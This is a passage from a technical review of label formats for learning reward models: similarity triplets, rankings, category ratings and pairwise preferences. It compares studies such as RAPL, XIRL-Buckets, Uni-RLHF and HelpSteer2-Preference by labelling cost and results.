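Suppose a project asks $S$ similarity queries that take $t_s$ seconds each, and the representation then saves each user $p$ preferences that take $t_p$ seconds each. The first stage saves time overall if the number of users is greater than

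$$\frac{S\,t_s}{p\,t_p}.$$

The table uses the illustrative times from the earlier cost example, 21 seconds for a query about three clips and 13 for a pair.

| Similarity queries | Preferences saved per user | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4 |
| 100 | 200 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4 |

One person with three different preferences counts as three users here, because each preference needs its own reward model. For a single fixed task, 1,000 similarity queries would be worthwhile only if they reduced the number of preference labels needed by more than 1,600. Most of the studies of simulated movement collected fewer labels than that in total.

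The human study doesn't show whether the ten participants saved any time. At these rates, 100 similarity answers take as long as about 160 preferences, and each reward model was trained on only 70 preferences. A random network trained on 230 preferences per person might have done just as well, but the study didn't test one. The case for SIRL is much stronger when most users give no similarity answers.

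### RAPL: rankings that train an encoder

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, apply a related idea to video, but their annotator ranks three clips by quality. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), works as follows:

1. The annotator ranks three videos from best to worst.
2. The best becomes the anchor, the middle one the positive example and the worst the negative example.
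3. An encoder, which is a network that has already learned from photographs, turns each frame into 32 numbers. Training adjusts its last layer to bring the positive example closer to the anchor than the negative one.
4. The robot earns reward when its frames match those of a video the user likes.

If A is the anchor, B the positive example and C the negative one, the encoder's training maximises

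$$\frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)} + e^{-d(A,C)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with distances in place of returns, and a minus sign because a smaller distance is better. The distance $d$ is between two whole videos, and RAPL measures it with optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs up the frames of the two videos so that the total difference between the encoder's outputs for paired frames is as small as possible.

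Suppose the robot's clip and the demonstration each have three frames, with these costs:

| Robot's frame | Demonstration frame 1 | Demonstration frame 2 | Demonstration frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Matching the frames in order gives a total of 0.8, and swapping the first two gives 0.7, the lowest total. Each frame has a third of the weight, so the distance is 0.23, and the robot's three frames earn rewards of -0.13, -0.07 and -0.03. The rewards add up to minus the distance, so the policy with the highest return stays closest to the demonstration. (In practice, RAPL uses a smoothed calculation that can divide one frame's weight among several others.) As the swap shows, the matching ignores the order of events, so a robot that did the right things in the wrong order could still earn a high reward, unless the encoder makes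 early and late frames look different.

RAPL uses only part of the information in a ranking. If A is best and C is worst, the encoder learns only that A should be closer to B than to C. If the annotator had given the opposite ranking, the encoder would learn that C should be closer to B than to A. A map with B in the middle satisfies both. The encoder therefore learns which end is good from the demonstration, not from the rankings.

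RAPL's representation is also harder to share between users than SIRL's. Suppose a user dislikes passing over the laptop and dislikes tilting the mug twice as much. One clip has only the laptop mistake, another only the tilt, and a third has both. They rank in that order, so RAPL pulls the first two together although their faults differ, and pushes the third away although it shares a fault with each. This could suit that user, but it would be misleading in a reward model for someone who only cares about the laptop.

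### Simulated results with 150 rankings

In the first tests, a stick-shaped agent pushed objects into a goal zone while avoiding a forbidden area in one task and keeping two objects together in another. With 150 simulated rankings, RAPL's policies succeeded about 80% and 60% of the time, roughly matching policies trained on the true reward. A reward model trained directly on the same rankings was also competitive.

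The direct model did much worse with a simulated robot arm that had to push two objects together. RAPL reached about 70%, again close to the true reward, while no alternative got much above 10%. Doubling the direct model's labels to 300 helped only slightly. Its scores partly followed the true reward, with a rank correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.59 for RAPL, but not closely enough to train a good policy. The parts of the image that most influenced the direct model were often the robot arm and the background, while RAPL was influenced mainly by the objects and the goal.

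In an extended version of this work, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, report how RAPL's success on this task depends on the number of rankings:

| Rankings | Viewings | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 45% |
| 50 | 150 | 58% |
| 100 | 300 | 65% |
| 150 | 450 | 70% |

These are good results for so few labels, but RAPL also used ten expert demonstrations to compute the reward, while the direct model had none. The demonstrations alone don't explain the gap, because several encoders trained without human rankings also failed with the same transport reward. The simulated annotator made no mistakes, and the researchers chose the pool of videos so that true returns were spread evenly from bad to good. A real project couldn't choose its videos this way in advance, and its early clips would be mostly bad.

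One set of rankings also worked for more than one robot. When RAPL learned a reward from videos of one brand of arm, a different arm trained with that reward did about as well as with the true reward, whereas the alternatives rarely got above zero. In the pushing world, a medium stick trained with rankings of a short stick's behaviour succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the short stick, which has more trouble keeping objects together. The labelling effort can therefore be spread over several robots as well as several users.

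### The claim of five times less data

The extended study also used a real robot arm and human rankings. For each of three tasks, the arm started with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations, which could do the task but often did it in a way the user disliked. The arm would touch the inside of a cup, squeeze a bag of chips in the middle, or pick up a fork by its tines.

The user ranked 20 triplets per task to train RAPL. RAPL's reward then produced 200 synthetic rankings. The policy trained on these with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred behaviour more likely without reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the user judged the behaviour good.

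| Task | Original policy | Direct reward model, 20 rankings | Direct reward model, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 human rankings, no reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The claim of five times less human data comes from the last two columns, where 20 rankings matched 100 on average. The paper's conclusion overstates this as five times less than "prior methods" needed. The larger direct reward model had 60 rankings, so the ratio there is three. Nobody tested the direct model with 100 rankings, or the policy with fewer than 100 human rankings, so 50 might have been enough.

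The number of viewings may also differ by less than a factor of five. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs, so the 100 human rankings may have been of pairs, though the paper doesn't make this clear. If they were, they took 200 viewings compared with RAPL's 60, a ratio of 3.3.

With 15 trials per task, a gap of 0.1 is a difference of only one or two trials. RAPL's lead over the direct model with the same 20 rankings is convincing when all three tasks are combined. Its lead over the direct model with 60 rankings could be due to chance.

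Tian and colleagues estimate that collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. If that was an eight-hour day, each ranking took 2.4 minutes, more than 20 times as long as a preference between the short simulated clips in the study by White and colleagues. They probably spent much of that time running the robot and resetting the objects rather than judging videos. At the same rate, 20 rankings would take 48 minutes and 100 would take four hours. The time saved could be smaller, because RAPL's reward scores videos, so the robot still has to produce the behaviour for the synthetic rankings.

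### How many answers fix a map

Theory can give a rough idea of how many similarity answers are needed to learn a representation. The usual setting has $n$ items at unknown positions in $d$ dimensions, and the annotator says whether one item is closer to a second item or to a third. There are $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$ such questions, or 485,100 for 100 clips.

Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, prove that the number of questions needed to build a map consistent with all the answers grows at least as fast as $dn\log n$, for $n$ items in $d$ dimensions. Their proof adds one item at a time. Placing a new clip on the map requires knowing how the existing clips rank by distance from it. In two dimensions, most rankings are geometrically impossible. With ten existing clips, only 916 of the 3,628,800 rankings can occur. With 100, about 12.1 million can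 occur, and since each answer carries at most one bit, placing the next clip takes at least 24 answers. Adding up the minimums for each clip shows that a two-dimensional map of 100 clips needs at least about 1,760 answers, or 0.36% of all the questions.

However, this minimum assumes well-chosen questions. When questions come at random, an exact map takes nearly all the possible questions, because most have obvious answers and only a few distinguish between clips at almost equal distances. By the formula in the proof, placing a new clip among 100 would take at least 3,500 random questions out of 4,950 for an even chance of getting the whole ranking right.

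An approximate map takes far fewer. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, studied random questions with some wrong answers. They show that the extra loss in predicting new answers, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, shrinks at least as fast as

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,n\log n}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of answers. Halving this limit takes four times as many answers. Going from 100 clips to 200 takes about 2.3 times as many, whereas the total number of questions grows eightfold. The formula is useful for such ratios but not for setting a budget. With its scale constants set to 1, it would ask for more than 100 million answers to guarantee an extra loss below 0.1.

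*Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) recommends starting with $dn\log n$ to $2dn\log n$ answers and collecting more if the error is still falling. For 100 clips in two dimensions, that is 921 to 1,842 answers with natural logarithms, which would take about five to eleven hours at 21 seconds each. The lower figure can give only an approximate map, because an exact one needs 1,760 answers.

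Choosing questions adaptively should reduce how many are needed. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds one item at a time and skips any question that earlier answers settle. In simulations with up to 30 items, it needed far fewer questions than sorting the neighbours of each item separately. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that it comes close to the theoretical minimum. The algorithm assumes that every answer is correct, whereas *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* allows for mistakes and picks questions by expected information gain, the measure already described for pairs. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) extends this approach to questions about more than three items.

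The same theory supports sharing a map between users. Suppose each user has an ideal clip somewhere on the map and prefers clips that are closer to it. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) show in *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* that the number of well-chosen comparisons needed to rank $n$ clips in $d$ dimensions then grows only as $d\log n$. For 100 clips in two dimensions, the minimum is again 24, compared with 525 without a map. If each user saves 500 comparisons, a map that took 921 to 1,842 answers saves more labelling work than it took to build after three to six users. This estimate is close to a best case because it assumes an accurate map, consistent users and preferences that follow distance.

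It also needs a map with few dimensions. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) proves that agreeing with every triplet can require at least $n/2$ dimensions, or 50 for 100 clips. At $d = 50$, the low end of the practical rule would be about 23,000 answers.

SIRL and RAPL, by contrast, use networks that calculate a clip's position from the recording, so they can place clips that nobody has judged. The number of labels they need doesn't have to grow with the number of clips. It depends more on how hard the important features are to find in the recording, which would explain why SIRL needed more answers for the arm than for the grid, even though both tasks had four features.

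### How triplet queries fail

Annotators can judge similarity on features that don't matter to the task. Two clips may look alike because the camera angle is the same or the robot arm takes a similar path, even if the arm spills the coffee in only one. Some participants in the SIRL study judged the same trajectories differently depending on the viewpoint, because the screen showed a three-dimensional scene in two dimensions. Researchers can test for this by showing some triplets again from another angle. If many answers change, more labels of the same kind would mostly teach the network about the effects of camera angle.

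Telling annotators what to look for helps, but it removes part of the reason for using similarity queries. If the team already knows that height and distance to the laptop matter, it can measure them directly and learn their weights from a few preferences, as Tung and colleagues did. Similarity queries make more sense when people can recognise the important differences but can't list them.

The question is also hard when several features change at once. If clip A matches B in height and C in distance to the laptop, the annotator must decide which feature matters more. Some participants reported struggling with this, and their answers may have reflected what they wanted from the robot instead of what they saw. Bobu and colleagues suggest building the representation in rounds, with later queries based on the features found so far. Queries in which only one important feature changes would be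 easier to answer, but they wouldn't show how people weigh features against each other.

Choosing the most similar pair among three clips means making three comparisons, and by the time the third clip ends, the annotator may have forgotten details of the first. The SIRL interface let people replay clips and drew each trajectory's whole path, so they could compare the paths without relying on memory. A drawn path shows where an arm moves but not, for example, how gently it puts down a fork. Repeating some triplets with the clips in a different order would show whether memory is affecting the answers. Annotators may also get bored. Jamieson and Nowak cite research in which people found similarity questions about three items extremely tedious, which could lead to mistakes in long sessions. Answer times varied between triplets in the SIRL study, and Bobu and colleagues propose giving slow answers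 less weight.

Ranking queries also hide inconsistent cycles, because the annotator has to choose an order. A project that relies on rankings should therefore split a few of them into pairs and ask about each pair separately.

Finally, a good representation is of little use without a goal. RAPL needs videos of behaviour the user likes, and any bad habit in them becomes part of the reward. Its reward is highest when the robot matches the video exactly, so a robot that completes the task better than the demonstration can lose reward for being different. For a goal such as "run as fast as possible", there may be no suitable video. XTriplets, Mattson and colleagues' method, also relied on known goals, and the policies it trained performed poorly.

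SIRL avoids this by learning a reward from preferences on top of the representation, and the same step could be added to an encoder trained with RAPL. This would require some extra comparisons, but the robot could then learn that one behaviour is better than another even if nobody can demonstrate the best one.

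## Comparing the formats on the same task

Most of the studies so far tested one or two formats, each on its own tasks, so their label counts can't show which format needs the least labelling. Mattson and colleagues used all three formats on one block-pushing benchmark. They trained policies with about 600 category labels that were nearly as good as those trained with 5,000 preferences. Policies trained with a far larger number of ranked triplets were poor. But the methods also differed in how they learned from their labels, which could explain much of the result.

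### The block-pushing experiment

The agent has to push three blocks into a goal zone. Mattson and colleagues wanted a reward model that would work for a body absent from its training videos, so they trained the reward models on videos of the short stick, the long stick and the gripper, and kept the medium stick for testing.

Earlier work on this problem used only successful videos. To get a more realistic mixture, the team trained a good policy for each body, then made more and more of its actions random. They kept 200 trajectories per body for training and 400 for testing, split evenly by the number of blocks pushed into the zone. The reward models learned from 600 trajectories, and in about a quarter of these no block reached it.

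The team then trained medium-stick policies on each learned reward for 250,000 steps. Every 5,000 steps, they ran the policy 50 times and recorded its average true reward. They repeated this with five random seeds. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the labels.

### How each method used its labels

The preference method, X-RLHF, applies the Bradley–Terry procedure to video frames. It used 5,000 of the 179,700 possible pairs, so each trajectory appeared in about 17 comparisons. Some pairs showed two different bodies.

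The category method, XIRL-Buckets, adapts an earlier method called XIRL, which learns from successful videos without any labels. XIRL trains an encoder that turns each frame into 32 numbers, using a technique called temporal cycle-consistency:

1. Pick a frame in one video, at position $t$.
2. Find the frame in a second video whose 32 numbers are closest.
3. From there, find the closest frame back in the first video, at position $t'$.
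4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the loss $(t'-t)^2$.

If the search starts at frame 40 and returns to frame 44, the loss is 16. The loss changes smoothly because the matches are weighted averages over frames. The encoder can lower it by giving similar numbers to the same stage of the task, whichever body is doing it.

The reward then depends on how close the agent is to finishing. If $\phi(s)$ is the encoder's output for the current frame and $g$ is its average output for pictures of the finished task, the reward is

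$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the scale. With $\kappa = 1$, an agent whose squared distance from the goal falls from 9 to 4 sees its reward rise from -9 to -4.

The matching step fails when videos differ in quality. If the agent pushes all three blocks into the zone in one video and none in the other, the moment when the second block enters has no counterpart. XIRL-Buckets avoids this by sorting the trajectories into 18 categories of 32 each and matching frames only between videos in the same category. This makes 576 trajectories, which Mattson and colleagues round to 600 labels.

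The encoder never learns which category is best, because it uses only which videos share a category. Shuffling the category names would not change its training. Ignoring the order of the 18 categories discards only about 53 of the roughly 2,340 bits in the labels. But without that order, the labels can't distinguish good behaviour from bad, so the method depends on pictures of the finished task.

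XTriplets, the third method, learns an encoder from rankings of three trajectories, much as RAPL does, and uses the same goal-distance reward as XIRL-Buckets. It trained on 128,000 triplets (4,000 batches of 32). The team drew them at random with replacement from about 36 million possibilities, so nearly all would have been different.

### Policies and ranking accuracy

X-RLHF produced slightly better policies than XIRL-Buckets. XIRL trained on the same mixed videos without labels did much worse than both and rarely got even one block near the zone. XTriplets also did poorly, but Mattson and colleagues are inconsistent about how poorly. They first describe its policies as similar to those from a simple classifier that recognises pictures of the goal, and later write that it far outperformed that classifier.

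None of these methods matched XIRL trained only on successful videos, which did even better than the true reward. The true reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone, while XIRL's reward rose throughout the task, even when the agent went back for more blocks.

X-RLHF's learned reward was closer to the true reward. It jumped clearly as blocks went in but provided little guidance between jumps. Its policies used a single push to sweep in as many blocks as possible, and the learned reward increased little after the second block. More labels on the same fixed videos might not fix this. Mattson and colleagues suggest asking new questions as the policy develops, as in the standard preference procedure.

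The team also checked how well each reward model ranked the 400 test trajectories for each body. The table shows Kendall's tau between the learned and true returns.

| Method | Short stick | Long stick | Gripper | Medium stick (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| XTriplets | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
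| Goal classifier | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| XIRL, successful videos | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

For the unseen body, X-RLHF ordered 85% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71% for XIRL-Buckets and 67% for XTriplets. XIRL-Buckets ranked the medium-stick trajectories less accurately than XIRL, which used no labels, yet it produced far better policies. A project that compared formats only by ranking accuracy would therefore have rejected XIRL-Buckets, one of the two methods that worked.

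### From labels to hours

Mattson and colleagues point out that XIRL-Buckets needed far fewer labels than X-RLHF, but they didn't measure how long the labelling would take. At the speeds White and colleagues recorded (8.7 preferences or 14.03 ratings a minute), 5,000 preferences would take roughly 9.6 hours and 600 ratings roughly 43 minutes, a ratio of about 13.

This calculation combines two studies that have little in common. White and colleagues timed people sorting clips of one to two seconds into two categories. Choosing among 18 categories would surely take longer, and an annotator would need to watch more than two seconds to see how many blocks went in. The next table varies these assumptions.

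| Assumption | 5,000 preferences | 600 ratings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds from White and colleagues | 9.6 h | 43 min | 13 |
| Each rating takes 27.3 seconds | 9.6 h | 4.6 h | 2 |
| Three people rate each trajectory | 9.6 h | 2.1 h | 4 |
| Ten-second clips, same decision times | 33 h | 2.1 h | 16 |

The 27.3 seconds is how long people took to rate a painting in the study by Bethi and colleagues. Categories would lose their advantage only if each rating took more than 57 seconds, which seems unlikely for a short video. Longer clips increase the ratio because every preference requires two viewings.

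Sorting trajectories into eighteen equal categories would still be an odd task for a person. The agent can push in none, one, two or three blocks, so each of these results has to fill between four and five categories. The program could separate two-block trajectories by their exact reward, but a person would have to judge small differences in how early the blocks arrived. Trajectories in which no block reached the zone all have a true reward of zero, so even the program had no basis for dividing that quarter of the data. The team chose categories of 32 to match XIRL's batch size, not to suit human labellers. Four categories, one for each number of blocks, would be much easier to use, but the study didn't test them.

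The number of preferences is even more doubtful. X-RLHF used 5,000, but neither the main results nor the appendices include a run with fewer, so it may not have needed that many. At the same speeds, a person could give 372 preferences in the 43 minutes that the ratings would take, so if X-RLHF did equally well with 372, categories would save no time. If it needed 1,000, which would take 1.9 hours, categories would still be nearly three times as fast.

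Choosing the pairs more carefully might also have reduced the number needed, since X-RLHF sampled them at random. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared random pairs with pairs on which several reward models disagreed, using 100 crowdworker labels for each method. On recordings of a hopping robot, the policy scored 43 with random pairs and 63 with the selected ones, where 100 is expert performance. On a maze task, the scores were 47 and 64. Each score is an average of only three runs, but the gains are large for the same number of labels.

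At the illustrative 21 seconds per ranking, 128,000 triplet rankings would take nearly 750 hours. A project could obtain the same labels in far less time by sorting the trajectories first. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, puts 600 items in order with at most 4,977 comparisons, which would take about 9.5 hours, and the resulting order gives the ranking for every possible triplet. This is a low estimate because it assumes that someone answers every comparison correctly, but it shows that the number of training triplets is a poor measure of human effort.

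### Format or method?

A team could have trained X-RLHF on the category labels. If the program scored trajectories in the same way for both formats, 18 categories of 32 trajectories each determine the order of 156,672 pairs, or 95% of all pairs of sorted trajectories. Drawing 5,000 preferences from those pairs would give X-RLHF almost the same training data as before, using 576 ratings. Its reward model would presumably rank trajectories about as well as the original did. The difference between 0.80 and 0.52 in Kendall's tau therefore comes mainly from how the learning methods used the labels, and can't be a measure of how much information each kind of label contains.

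A person's mistakes would weaken this shortcut, but simulated labels contain none, so in this experiment the derived pairs would have been correct.

XIRL-Buckets and XTriplets also had an advantage over X-RLHF because they used goal pictures to compute the reward, and X-RLHF had none. Someone has to collect these pictures, but taking a handful of photographs of a finished task may be much less work than several hours of labelling.

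Training the goal-distance reward directly on preferences, in a variant called XPrefs, didn't help. The policies were almost the same as X-RLHF's because the encoder can learn any function of the frame and add $g$ to it, which cancels the $g$ in the reward formula. XPrefs is then just X-RLHF with a reward that can't be positive. Repeatedly updating the goal during training also made XPrefs train badly, since each update moved the target.

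The triplet result is the weakest evidence about how well a format works. XTriplets measured straight-line distances between encoder outputs instead of using RAPL's optimal transport, and Mattson and colleagues suspect that this simpler distance or the mixed-quality data caused the poor performance. Their loss formula may be another cause. They describe the best trajectory as the anchor, as in RAPL, but the formula printed in their paper compares the best-to-middle distance with the middle-to-worst distance. If three trajectories are evenly spaced along a line from best to worst, those distances are equal, so the loss would keep changing an arrangement that is already in the right order. The formula may only be a misprint, but if the code used it too, XTriplets wasn't a fair test of RAPL's idea.

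The most convincing comparison in the experiment is between XIRL-Buckets and XIRL on mixed videos. Both used the same videos, network settings and goal pictures, and the only major difference was that XIRL-Buckets matched videos within categories. Sorting the videos into categories turned a method that failed almost completely into one of the two best. So coarse quality labels can be very useful when a learning method already gets most of its information from the videos. This doesn't show that ratings would replace preferences in a method that depends entirely on human labels.

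### Ratings and comparisons of the same segments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) held more of these things constant in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They tested six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise comparisons, in ten environments: six simulated robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. For each environment, they collected 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from policies at different stages of training, and used these to create about 10,000 labels of each kind. They used the same network and training settings for the rating and comparison reward models, and trained the policies in the same way.

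Only the labels and the loss changed. For comparisons, the team used the Bradley–Terry loss. For ratings, they trained the model to predict the number itself, with the loss

$$(v - \hat R)^2,$$

where $v$ is the rating and $\hat R$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the segment. If a segment has a rating of 7 and the model predicts a total of 5, the loss is 4. This is simpler than the methods of White and colleagues or Kharyal and colleagues, and it treats the gap between ratings of 2 and 3 as equal to the gap between 9 and 10. That assumption was true here because the program divided the range of returns into ten equal bands, but it may not hold for people.

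With correct labels, neither format was clearly better across the environments. Metz and colleagues conclude that other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons, which challenges the common assumption that comparisons are best. Policies trained from some kinds of feedback reached expert performance in three environments. In others, including the swimming robot and the four-legged ant, policies trained on learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

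The formats differed more when labels were scarce. In a further test on the six robots, performance dropped noticeably with ratings as the number of labels fell, but less with comparisons. The test had only three runs for each amount of data. Metz and colleagues also warn that they calculated the rating bands from the full set of 10,000 segments before taking smaller samples, so the test may not represent a project that starts with only a few ratings.

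The test also compared equal numbers of labels, not equal amounts of time. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, 10,000 ratings take 11.9 hours and 10,000 comparisons take 19.2 hours, so a project could collect 61% more ratings than comparisons in the same time. That would make up some of the difference, though the published results don't show how much.

Metz and colleagues then added errors to the labels by shifting ratings at random and reversing preferences when random changes to the two returns switched their order. On the two robots they examined most closely, the rewards learned from both formats became noticeably less similar to the true reward. The performance of the resulting policies was often surprisingly robust to this loss of accuracy.

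This error test probably makes comparisons look easier than they are for people. The program had already removed the pairs that people find hardest, those whose returns differed by less than 10% of the overall standard deviation. The program also made few mistakes on obvious pairs, whereas Metz and colleagues acknowledge that people can misclick or misunderstand the task. Ratings had no similar filter, so segments close to a category boundary stayed in the data.

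### Human and simulated labels on the same recordings

Simulated labels are the main weakness of both comparisons. Yuan and colleagues show how results change when people provide the labels instead of a program and everything else stays the same. Their software also supports ratings, but their large experiments used only pairwise preferences, so they can't show which format is better.

About 100 crowdworkers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics compared pairs of clips. The researchers gave them five worked examples for each task and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on questions with known expert answers. In a trial on a left-turn driving task, these measures raised agreement with experts to 98%. They also add to the cost, since someone has to write the expert answers and the project pays for labels it discards.

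The team trained reward models on both kinds of label, using either a simple network or a transformer, which can take the order of events into account. They then trained policies with three standard algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC. The table shows average scores over nine sets of recordings of simulated robots walking, hopping and running, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

| Algorithm | Reward network | Program's labels | Crowd's labels |
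|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Simple | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Simple | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, the crowd's labels and the program's labels led to almost the same scores. With TD3BC, the program's labels led to scores 23 points higher on the simple network, but the crowd's led to scores 8 points higher on the transformer. The same crowd labels produced scores from 50 to 73, depending on the algorithm and network. Changing the algorithm or network can therefore affect the score as much as any difference between label formats. This is a serious problem for the block-pushing experiment, which used a different learning method for each format.

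On five Atari games, with 2,000 comparisons each, crowd labels led to higher average scores than the program's labels did on every game. Most of the differences were too small to matter, except on Breakout, where crowd labels led to a score of 33.5 against 3.0, and perhaps Q\*bert, where the scores were 11,302 and 8,171. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, by contrast, human labels usually did worse than simulated ones. Timing may explain part of the difference, because their annotators had to label clips while the agent was still learning, whereas the crowdworkers judged existing recordings.

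These results suggest that simulated comparisons are a reasonable substitute for human ones, at least with a stable algorithm such as IQL, but they don't support the same conclusion about simulated ratings. A program that sorts trajectories into 18 or ten exact bands is often more consistent than people are, so the ratings may be the less realistic labels in both format comparisons.

### Ratings and preferences from people

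*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares the two formats for language models, using human labels for both. Annotators read a prompt and two replies, then scored each reply on a five-point scale from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. The same annotators then said which reply was better and by how much: slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both replies as invalid. Three to five people usually judged each pair.

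Annotators' preferences largely followed their ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons captured differences that the five-point scale missed.

The researchers trained reward models from the same language model and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of replies in which one is known to be better. The overall score is the average accuracy on four kinds of prompt. One of these, Chat-Hard, tests whether a model can tell a good reply from a great one.

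| Labels | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Ratings on all five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Preferences, strength as a minimum gap | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Preferences, strength as a weight | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Strength can enter the Bradley–Terry loss as a minimum gap or as a weight. Let $\Delta$ be the predicted score of the preferred reply minus that of the other, let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths. The minimum-gap version uses $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$, which pushes the model to put a wider gap between the two scores when the preferred reply is much better. The weighted version uses $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$, which has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.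 The weighted version worked better, perhaps because it doesn't assume how far apart the scores should be.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The results support this, since ratings and weighted preferences differ by only 0.3 points, a gap that chance could easily produce with fewer than 3,000 test pairs. Plain preferences trail by a more noticeable 1.5 points, mostly because of lower scores on Chat-Hard and on prompts that test safety.

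The comparison of cost is less clear. Each pair of replies received two helpfulness ratings but only one preference, so the rating model had twice as many human answers per pair. Reading probably took most of the annotators' time, and they had to read both replies either way. They also gave their preferences just after scoring the same replies, which may have made the two formats more alike than they would be in separate projects.

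The preferences also needed heavy filtering. The team kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, then discarded 10% of pairs because people still disagreed too much and another 22% because the average preference was close to zero. At that rate, a project would have to pay for about 147 pairs to end up with 100. Filtering raised agreement on preferences from 0.49 to 0.88, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. That is higher than the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, but the team had already removed the hardest pairs, so it isn't evidence that people agree more when they compare than when they rate.

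In early experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on preference pairs derived from the ratings, with disappointing results. They suggest that people who score replies one at a time aren't thinking about small differences between them. Training X-RLHF on category labels should work with a program's exact categories, but this result is a reason for caution with human ratings, which may be better used in a method designed for them.

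Ratings also let a project discard replies that score below a set threshold, because the rating model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best model trained on preferences gave scores from -33.5 to 2.7, which only make sense relative to scores for other replies to the same prompt. For robot trajectories, a similar absolute scale could help a team decide whether a policy is good enough to use.

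RewardBench measures only how often a model picks the better reply, and the main policy experiments relied on the combined model or on preferences. When the team trained policies directly on the preferences, without a reward model, adding information about how strong each preference was made almost no difference on Arena Hard, a test of difficult prompts. The score was 52.8 without it and 52.6 or 52.9 with it. The extra accuracy from graded answers may therefore matter less than the reward-model scores suggest.

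### Using more than one format

In the study by Wang and colleagues, starting from the rating model and then training on weighted preferences gave 93.7, better than either kind of label alone. Doing the same with plain preferences gave 92.7, slightly below the 93.0 from ratings alone. A second format seems to help only if its labels contain new information and the loss uses it.

Metz and colleagues took a simpler approach and trained a separate reward model on each of their six kinds of feedback, then averaged the predictions. On the running cheetah, averaging did as well as the best single kind of feedback, but on the walker it did no better than the average single kind. In a smaller preliminary experiment on the cheetah, every pair that excluded corrective feedback, in which an expert improves on the agent's behaviour, did better than either kind alone. Averaging can therefore carry over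 the errors of a poor reward model, even when the others are good.

*MAVRL* (2026) learns one reward from all the labels instead of training separate models. It uses a different formula for each kind of feedback to calculate how likely a label is under a given reward, then combines these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so nobody has to set each format's weight by hand. The paper reports that this method recovers the true reward better and produces more robust policies across several benchmarks.

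Mattson and colleagues suggest combining X-RLHF with XIRL-Buckets, because one gives clear rewards when blocks go in and the other might give more guidance in between. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, testing this by adding 600 ratings to 5,000 preferences would increase the labelling time by only about 7%.

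## Deciding how many labels to collect

Most of the comparisons between formats used one fixed number of labels, so they are little help in deciding when to stop labelling. Extra labels usually make a reward model more accurate, but each one helps less than the last, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy.

### Halving the error takes four times the labels

The theory is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot arm's height above the table and its distance from a laptop. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that fitting the Bradley–Terry model then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two clips' features. With $d$ features and $n$ labels, the error in the learned weights shrinks roughly in proportion to

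$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

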